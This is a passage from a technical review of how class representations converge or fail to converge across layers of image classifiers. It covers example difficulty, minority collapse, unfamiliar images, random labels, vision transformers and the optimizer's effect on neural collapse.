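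Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 250 networks for each combination, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. The average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks were more likely to label held-out images correctly if those images had a low depth, and they usually settled on the labels of such images earlier in training.

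The depth of an image was similar across networks, especially between ResNet18 and VGG16, which suggests that it depends on the picture and not only on chance in training. It could change a lot, however, depending on whether the image was in the training set. This table describes the four extremes, with examples from CIFAR-10's bird class:

| Depth when held out | Depth when used in training | Kind of image | Birds |
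|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Typical of its class | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class, or has the wrong label | Birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Resembles its own class and another one | Ostriches |
| High | High | Unclear, or from a rare subclass | Blurred or unusual birds |

Typical images fit the common picture well. They already had neighbours of their own class in the earliest layers tested, and the proportion of such neighbours rose steadily with depth. Ambiguous images joined a class only in the deep layers, often the wrong one. A smooth rise in average neighbour purity can therefore partly reflect different images joining a class at different layers.

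Mislabelled images can move from one class to another between layers. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels and trained a VGG16 on them. The neighbours of mislabelled images still tended to indicate the original class in the earlier layers, but increasingly indicated the new label in the later ones.

A picture of a dog with the label "truck" would start among the dogs in the shallow layers and end among the trucks in the deep ones. Neighbour purity therefore rises when measured by the training labels, though only in the later layers, but falls when measured by what the pictures show. The fall is the opposite of what the neighbour version of the claim predicts.

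### When the middle layers are right and the output is wrong

A network can also classify an image correctly at an intermediate layer and wrongly at the output, even when the image has the correct label. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, say that a network overthinks when it reaches the right answer before its last layer, and they call this destructive if the final output is wrong. They added classifiers to the intermediate layers of four kinds of network and compared the classifiers' answers with the final output. For about half of the images that the full network misclassified, at least one of the added classifiers was right.

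That figure probably overstates how often a network loses a clear answer, because an image counts if any of several classifiers was right. If six classifiers guessed independently among ten classes, at least one would be right for 47% of images. Real classifiers don't guess independently, but some of their correct answers on difficult images will still be due to luck. A stricter count would include only images that several consecutive layers classified correctly.

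Baldock and colleagues found a more extreme case in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They selected the 100 images that most clearly had a high depth when held out and a low depth when used in training, such as the ostriches. At the fourth layer tested, the most common label among each image's neighbours was correct for 98% of these images, but the network's output was correct for only 25%.

The way the images were selected explains much of this gap. A low depth in training means that an image's early neighbours already share its true class, and a high depth when held out means that they disagree with the network's final answer. If the early neighbours are much the same in both cases, the final answer for the held-out image must usually be wrong. The result shows that such images exist, but not that they are common. If the network used the fourth layer's answer for all 100, its accuracy on CIFAR-10's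 50,000 training images, measured when they are held out, would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points.

Alsallakh and colleagues saw the same effect for whole classes. GoogLeNet was less accurate than the shallower AlexNet on classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". A linear classifier they trained on GoogLeNet's intermediate layers classified these images better than the network's own output did. They suggest that classes made up of simple features don't benefit from many layers.

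The claim reverses for some images and classes. An ostrich's neighbours are mostly birds in a middle layer but mostly other things near the output, so its neighbour purity falls. For ping-pong balls, a linear classifier becomes less able to identify the class in deeper layers. Both can happen while the averages over all images keep improving, because more images improve than worsen.

### Rare classes that merge with each other

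The even spacing of class means in neural collapse depends on the classes having similar numbers of images. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that when some classes are much rarer than others, the rare classes can merge with each other. They call this minority collapse.

Fang and colleagues studied a simplified model in which training can move the last hidden layer's activation vectors freely, within a limit on their average size. The final layer's weights have a similar limit. Some classes have many images and the rest have few. Fang and colleagues prove that as the ratio of images in a common class to images in a rare class grows toward infinity, the final layer's weights for the rare classes become identical. In their calculations, this already happened once the ratio passed a finite threshold. Two classes with the same weights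 get the same score for every image (apart from any constant added to each score), so the network can't tell their images apart.

They also trained VGG and ResNet networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with most images of some classes removed. As the imbalance grew, the angles between the rare classes' weights shrank towards zero, as the model predicts.

Separating rare classes from one another barely reduces the average loss, because they contain so few images. Suppose five classes have 5,000 images each and five have only 5 each. If the network recognises that an image belongs to a rare class but gives all five rare classes equal probability, its cross-entropy loss on that image is $\ln 5\approx1.61$. Rare images make up about 0.1% of the data, so this adds only 0.0016 to the average loss. If all ten classes were the same size, the same failure on those five would add 0.80.

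A rough calculation also shows why there is a threshold. Start with two rare classes that have merged, and move their weights apart by a small amount $\delta$ and their activation vectors apart by $\varepsilon$. The loss falls only if both change, so the benefit is proportional to $\delta\varepsilon$ and to the share $s$ of images that are rare. Larger weights and activations use up some of the limited total size, at a cost proportional to $\delta^2+\varepsilon^2$. If $\delta=\varepsilon$, the net change is approximately

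$$(2b-sa)\,\delta^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that set the size of the benefit and the cost. If $s$ is below $2b/a$, any small separation makes the total worse, so the two classes stay merged.

The images of each rare class do come together here, but in the same place as those of other rare classes. The distance between the rare class means shrinks towards zero, so relative spread can rise for these classes even as images approach their own class mean. The opposite of the relative-spread version of the claim is then true, and the network's final layer can no longer identify the class from the last hidden layer.

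Moderate imbalance doesn't seem to be enough to cause this. He and Su's law still held when some classes had five times as many images as others. The results on minority collapse concern the last hidden layer and the final weights, so they don't show whether rare classes are still separate in earlier layers.

### Unfamiliar and shifted images

Images may also fail to merge if the network never learned their class, or if they look different from its training images. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested both cases with a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet. They used only the layer just before the classifier.

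They divided each activation vector by the sum of its values, so that the result $P_x$ gives each unit's share of the total activation. They did the same with the average vector of 100 reference images to get a typical pattern $Q_c$ for the class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how far an image departs from that pattern:

$$D(P_x\|Q_c)=\sum_k P_x(k)\log\frac{P_x(k)}{Q_c(k)}$$

For example, suppose the typical pattern divides the activation equally between two units. An image with the same pattern scores 0, while an image with all its activation in one of the units scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

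Pictures of cats, dogs and cars had patterns close to the typical pattern for their own group. Each of these groups covers several ImageNet labels, such as different breeds, so images can have similar patterns even when their labels differ. Cat patterns were also more similar to dog patterns than to car patterns.

The researchers then tested microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral designs, neither of which has an ImageNet label. Both groups had much higher internal divergence, and the networks' labels for them were scattered. The most common label covered 15% of microscope images and 22% of rangoli images in ResNet-50, and 12% and 14% in MobileNetV2. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of these images, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars. However, Ponde and colleagues combined related labels, such as cat breeds, for the familiar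 groups, which makes the predictions for those groups look more consistent.

For the unfamiliar groups, the claim that images of one kind lie close to their average fails at this layer. This is unsurprising, since training did not push the networks to group rangoli pictures together. Rangoli designs and microscope images may also vary more than pictures of cats. Running the same test on the raw pixels or an untrained network would help separate these explanations.

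The researchers also compared street pictures from India and Turkey. Turkish streets were consistently further from the typical Indian pattern than other Indian streets were. Ponde and colleagues describe this as a shift within one class, but ImageNet has no class for roads, so it isn't clear that training would have led the networks to group them. The pictures also came from different collections, so differences in cameras or image quality could have contributed to the gap.

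Sleeping and standing cats, by contrast, were about equally close to the typical pattern for sleeping cats. This fits the claim that a network discards differences that don't affect the label. But it doesn't show that the activations contain no information about pose, because the measure could miss a difference as small as the one between aeroplanes and dogs in the collapsed ResNet-18. A linear probe trained to tell sleeping cats from standing ones would be a better test.

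Ponde and colleagues measured only one layer, so their results can't show whether the network never grouped unfamiliar images or grouped them earlier and then separated them on the way to the output. The second possibility is plausible, since Masarczyk and colleagues found that probes usually recognised unfamiliar classes best just before the tunnel's compressing layers. If the network represented rangoli pictures more similarly in its middle layers than at the end, their merging would have reversed.

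## How far the pattern depends on labels, architecture and training

Training on labels is the obvious explanation for why images of the same class come together. One way to test this is to compare each layer of a trained network with the same layer before training, as Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019) did in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*.

### Trained and untrained layers

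Waagen and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional layers, two pooling steps, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and ten outputs. They trained five copies on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10, and five on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels.

To measure how well a layer separates two classes, they linked all the images of both classes with the shortest possible network of connections, called a minimal spanning tree. With $n$ images per class, the separation is

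$$H = 1-\frac{S}{n}$$

where $S$ is the number of connections that join images of different classes. For 1,000 images per class, the tree has 1,999 connections. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, about 1,000 of these cross between classes and $H$ is near 0. If the classes are far apart, only one does and $H$ is 0.999.

Like neighbour purity, $H$ can be high even if a class forms several groups. If each class consisted of ten tight, well-separated groups, at most 19 connections would cross between the classes, and $H$ would still be at least 0.98.

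In the raw pixels, $H$ was between 0.9 and 1 for all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. For the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, with the lowest values for cats versus dogs and birds versus deer.

Before training, the hidden layers left the average separation almost unchanged. Waagen and colleagues cite a theorem that random projections into enough dimensions roughly preserve the distances between points. In the output layer, which has only ten dimensions, the average fell by about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.14 to 0.22 on MNIST.

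This table shows how much higher the average separation of training images was after training than before, as a range over the five networks:

| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Third convolution | 0.00 | 0.10 to 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Second pooling step | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.13 to 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
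| 512 units, after the activation function | 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Ten outputs | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

A permutation test checked whether a difference could be due to chance. It shuffled the 45 trained and 45 untrained values between two groups 50,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages differed by at least as much as the real ones. On CIFAR-10, all five networks passed from the third convolution on, except for one network at one step. None passed at the first convolution.

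The test is only approximate because each class appears in nine of the 45 pairs, which means the values are not independent. It also ignores which trained and untrained values belong to the same pair of classes. Since the pairs differ so much from each other, the test could miss small changes in the early layers.

On MNIST, training hardly changed the hidden layers. The gain at the outputs came mostly from the trained output layer preserving a separation that the random one partly destroyed. How much merging labels cause therefore depends on how well the raw images are already grouped.

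On CIFAR-10, much of the gain in separation did not carry over to held-out images. In the first network, the changes across all layers add up to a rise of about 0.54 for training images but only 0.32 for held-out images.

The clearest gains on held-out images came at the second pooling step and the outputs. This pooling step raised the separation by 0.06 to 0.15, but the activation function just before it had lowered the separation by 0.03 to 0.12, so the two steps together added only 0.03 to 0.07.

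### Random labels

Shuffling the labels shows what training does when the images in a class have nothing in common. Each class is a random sample of the same pictures, so an image labeled "cat" is as likely to show a truck as a cat. In the raw pixels, $H$ was close to 0 for all pairs.

After 200 epochs, the outputs separated the training images of these meaningless classes almost perfectly. On held-out images, no layer consistently increased the separation in all five networks. Waagen and colleagues conclude that the network's fully connected layers had memorised the labels.

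Merging on training images, which most studies of spread rely on, is therefore weak evidence that a network has found something the images share.

The shuffled labels also produced a real example of classes that a linear classifier can distinguish although their images are still mixed. In the last hidden layer, which has 512 units, the average separation after the activation function was only about 0.24. In the outputs, which are weighted sums of those 512 values, it was close to 1. The hidden layer must already have contained directions that distinguished the classes, even though most of the distance between images had little to do with their labels.

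### Digits without labels

Schilling and colleagues trained deep belief networks on MNIST one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer learns to reproduce the activations of the layer below. They used the labels only afterwards, to calculate the discrimination value, which falls as classes separate.

The value fell for about 30 layers and then slowly rose. The pattern was almost identical whether the layers kept the same width or became narrower, so the narrowing did not cause it. The easily distinguished digits 0, 1 and 6 started out better separated than 4, 7 and 9, and their separation improved faster.

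Schilling and colleagues suggest that layers trained this way tend to compress images into fewer effective dimensions, which brings similar images together. They suggest that the rise after layer 30 happens because the network starts to merge different digits, since it has no information about which differences matter. The rise did not appear when they used only some of the digits, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

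Images of a class can therefore draw together over many layers even when training uses no labels. But MNIST is an unusually favourable case. Images of the same digit already overlap closely in their pixels, so a method that groups similar images will largely group them by digit.

Photographs are different, as the value of 0.05 for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 shows. Two cats can differ more in their pixels than a cat and a dog on the same sofa. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network without labels on photographs, aeroplanes and cars became harder to separate than in the raw pixels. Training deep belief networks on MNIST digits placed at random positions would show how much of the result depends on this overlap.

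### Vision transformers

In a convolutional network, a shallow unit receives input from only a small part of the image. This alone could explain why simple patterns appear in shallow layers and whole objects in deeper ones. A vision transformer doesn't have this limit, because all its patches can exchange information from the first block.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare the layers within each of four vision transformers and two ResNets, mostly trained on 300 million images. The ResNets had distinct stages, with low similarity between shallow and deep layers, while similarity was high almost throughout the vision transformers.

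They also found that the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the vision transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The final third of the vision transformer's layers was less similar to any ResNet layer.

Shortcuts explain much of the uniformity. In both kinds of network, a shortcut adds a layer's input $z$ to the result $f(z)$ of its calculation:

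$$z_{\ell+1}=z_\ell+f(z_\ell)$$

If $f(z)$ is small compared with $z$, the activations change little. Raghu and colleagues found that the length of $z$ relative to that of $f(z)$ was much higher in the vision transformer than in ResNet50. When they trained vision transformers without the shortcuts in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to those after it. Removing the shortcuts from a middle block also lowered accuracy by about 4%.

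This doesn't mean that images of a class merge less in vision transformers, because CKA can stay high while they merge.

The class token complicates the comparison further. This is an extra vector that many vision transformers process alongside the image patches and use to predict the label. It is the same for every image at the input, so all images start at the same point, whatever their class. Measured by this vector, images of the same class can only move apart at first, contrary to the common view that they move closer together in deeper layers.

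Raghu and colleagues found that the class token passes mostly through the shortcuts in the first half of the network. But even small additions to the token can separate the classes, because it starts as the same vector for every image, and that vector cancels out when one image's token is subtracted from another's. This may be how the class token in Doimo's vision transformer reached a neighbour purity of 0.4 by the middle block. By contrast, the vectors for the image patches still correspond closely to their own positions in the picture at the last block.

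Direct measurements of spread in vision transformers mostly concern the input to the final classifier. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a six-block vision transformer on MNIST from three random starting points. The collapse ratio fell below 0.05 after 400 to 420 epochs and levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) argues that collapse is the best possible solution for certain deep networks with a penalty on large weights. It defines within-class and between-class matrices for every layer, but the collapse is at the last layer. Training also doesn't necessarily find an optimal solution.

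The small MNIST network also shows how much rescaling alone could change plain distance. A normalization step just before its classifier reduced the typical length of the class token about seventyfold, from 907 to 12.67.

### Concepts in vision transformers

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that concepts appear in much the same order in vision transformers as in convolutional networks. They studied four vision transformers that share the same structure of 12 blocks with 768 units each. One learned from class labels, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, MAE by filling in hidden parts of images, and CLIP by matching images to captions.

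The researchers showed each network about 113,000 images and recorded which ones activated each unit most strongly. They then used CLIP to choose, from a list of 20,000 words, the one that best matched those images. They kept only the units whose match was above average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 per layer.

Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four networks and had almost disappeared by the last. Objects and living things were the main categories in the late layers. The hierarchy therefore doesn't require units that take input from only a small part of the image.

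The number of different concepts rose from fewer than 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. In the first layer of the network trained on labels, 19 units had the label "green", whereas in late layers most labels appeared only once or twice.

This result doesn't show whether several concepts merge into one per class, although it looks like the opposite of merging. The count covers all classes together, unlike the one in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, so it can rise because the network distinguishes more kinds of object, even if concepts merge within each class.

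A unit's label is also only a rough description of what it does. In an earlier test of the labelling method, people judged 55% to 80% of the labels to be fitting. The network may still carry colour information after the colour labels disappear, because many units together can represent a colour even if none of them responds mainly to it.

### Models trained without class labels

The four networks differed most in the late layers. A high share of CLIP's units there, about a quarter, were for activities. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this is because captions often describe what people are doing. MAE had the fewest different concepts, with more emphasis on textures and materials. Further training on a narrower task, such as telling 200 bird species apart, generally reduced the number of concepts and shifted them towards the task.

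The late layers seem to depend more on the purpose of training than the early ones do. But the four networks also learned from different images, so the training method may not be the only cause.

For some models, the most useful layer comes before the last one. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, trained a family of models on images and videos with text, and found the best features for a wide range of tasks, including captioning, tracking and estimating depth, in the intermediate layers. This resembles the tunnel effect, in which late layers become less useful for unfamiliar classes.

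However, these models are trained on captions rather than class labels. Training brings an image close to its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. Two cat pictures with different captions have no shared target, and training may push them apart. The usefulness of a layer's features is also weak evidence of how close together it places pictures of the same class. An intermediate layer could be best for tracking because it preserves where things are, whether or not its cat pictures are close together. The finding is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about image classifiers, though it shows that the last layer need not be the natural end point of a network's processing.

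### Batch normalization

Small design choices can change the depth at which classes become distinct in a classifier. Potgieter and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each with and without batch normalization, using four random starting points for each version.

They averaged each feature map over its positions, scaled every image's vector to length 1, and calculated the Davies–Bouldin index from 15,000 training images:

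$$\text{DBI}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{j\ne i}\frac{d_i+d_j}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|}$$

Here $d_i$ is the average distance from the images of class $i$ to their class mean. If this distance is 1 for two classes whose means are 4 apart, the fraction is 0.5. The index uses only the largest fraction for each class, so cats and dogs can keep it high if they are close to each other, even if both are far from trucks. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes.

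The index fell with depth both with and without batch normalization. It was generally lower with batch normalization, except at layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. By layer 13, the last convolutional layer, the classes were almost completely separate. These results start at layer 6 because the values for earlier layers varied too much between starting points.

The effect on VGG-16 may not come from batch normalization alone. The networks with batch normalization used a learning rate ten times higher than those without it, and they labelled 86.0% of test images correctly, compared with 79.4%. On MNIST, both groups used the same learning rate, and their accuracy differed by only 0.05 percentage points. The MNIST comparison therefore isolates the effect of batch normalization better, though MNIST is the easier task.

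Potgieter and colleagues also clustered the images without using labels, trying 2 to 15 clusters at each layer and keeping the number that gave the lowest index. The best number started small and rose to ten, the number of classes, by the final layers. In VGG-16 without batch normalization, it fell considerably in the middle layers before rising again.

The rise fits better with classes separating from larger mixed groups, as in ResNet152, than with small groups joining. But a search that stops at 15 clusters can't detect dozens of small groups in the early layers.

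### The optimizer and weight decay

The most extensive study of training settings is *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,888 planned training runs cover two convolutional networks, three datasets, six optimizers, and 108 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each training step). All its measurements come from the last hidden layer and the final weights.

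Adam and AdamW, two of the most common optimizers, differ in how they apply weight decay. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $W$ the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $A$ the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient, one step is roughly

$$\text{Adam: } W \leftarrow W-\eta\,A(g+\lambda W), \qquad \text{AdamW: } W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\big(A(g)+\lambda W\big)$$

Adam's weight decay is coupled, since it passes through the rescaling together with the gradient. AdamW's is decoupled. Zhao and colleagues conclude that networks trained with AdamW do not reach neural collapse. Their results for the spread within classes are less negative:

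| Optimizer | Weight decay | Collapse ratio, standard settings | Collapse ratio, selected run | Weights' mismatch with class means, selected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The standard settings are for a nine-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST. For each optimizer, the selected run is the one whose final weights best matched the class means, among runs with over 99% training accuracy.

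With AdamW, the images of each class still merged, but the final weights did not line up with the class means. The collapse ratio fell by 97% from its starting value under standard settings, and by more than 99.5% in the selected run. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* also used AdamW for its vision transformer, which reached a similarly low collapse ratio.

The argument against collapse under AdamW is based on the sum of the final layer's weight vectors over all classes. In complete neural collapse this sum is zero, because the weights match the class means, which are centred on zero. Under ordinary SGD, the cross-entropy gradient does not change this sum. For one image with activation vector $h$, the gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the $p_k$ and the $y_k$ add up to 1 over all classes,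 so the gradients add up to zero. Weight decay then shrinks the sum of the random starting weights towards zero.

An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient breaks this balance. In a symmetric example with ten classes, each column of the gradient has one negative and nine positive entries. These add up to zero, but their signs add up to eight, so every step pushes the sum of the corresponding weights in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that with decoupled decay this sum settles at a value other than zero. The proof uses this simplified optimizer and assumes fixed, fully collapsed activation vectors, so it can't show that AdamW prevents images from merging.

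More weight decay also generally produced stronger collapse, as long as the network could still learn, and more momentum strengthened the effect in SGD. Two runs with different momentum reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in geometry. As coupled decay gradually replaced decoupled decay, the measures of collapse improved but validation accuracy hardly changed.

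None of this shows where in the network the merging happens. Shi and colleagues found that learning rate, batch size and dropout can shift the separation between shallow and deep layers, so the optimizer might shift it too.

Training may also stop before the last layer collapses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 over three runs each on Waterbirds (bird pictures) and CelebA (celebrity faces), and found no strong evidence of neural collapse within the standard number of training steps.
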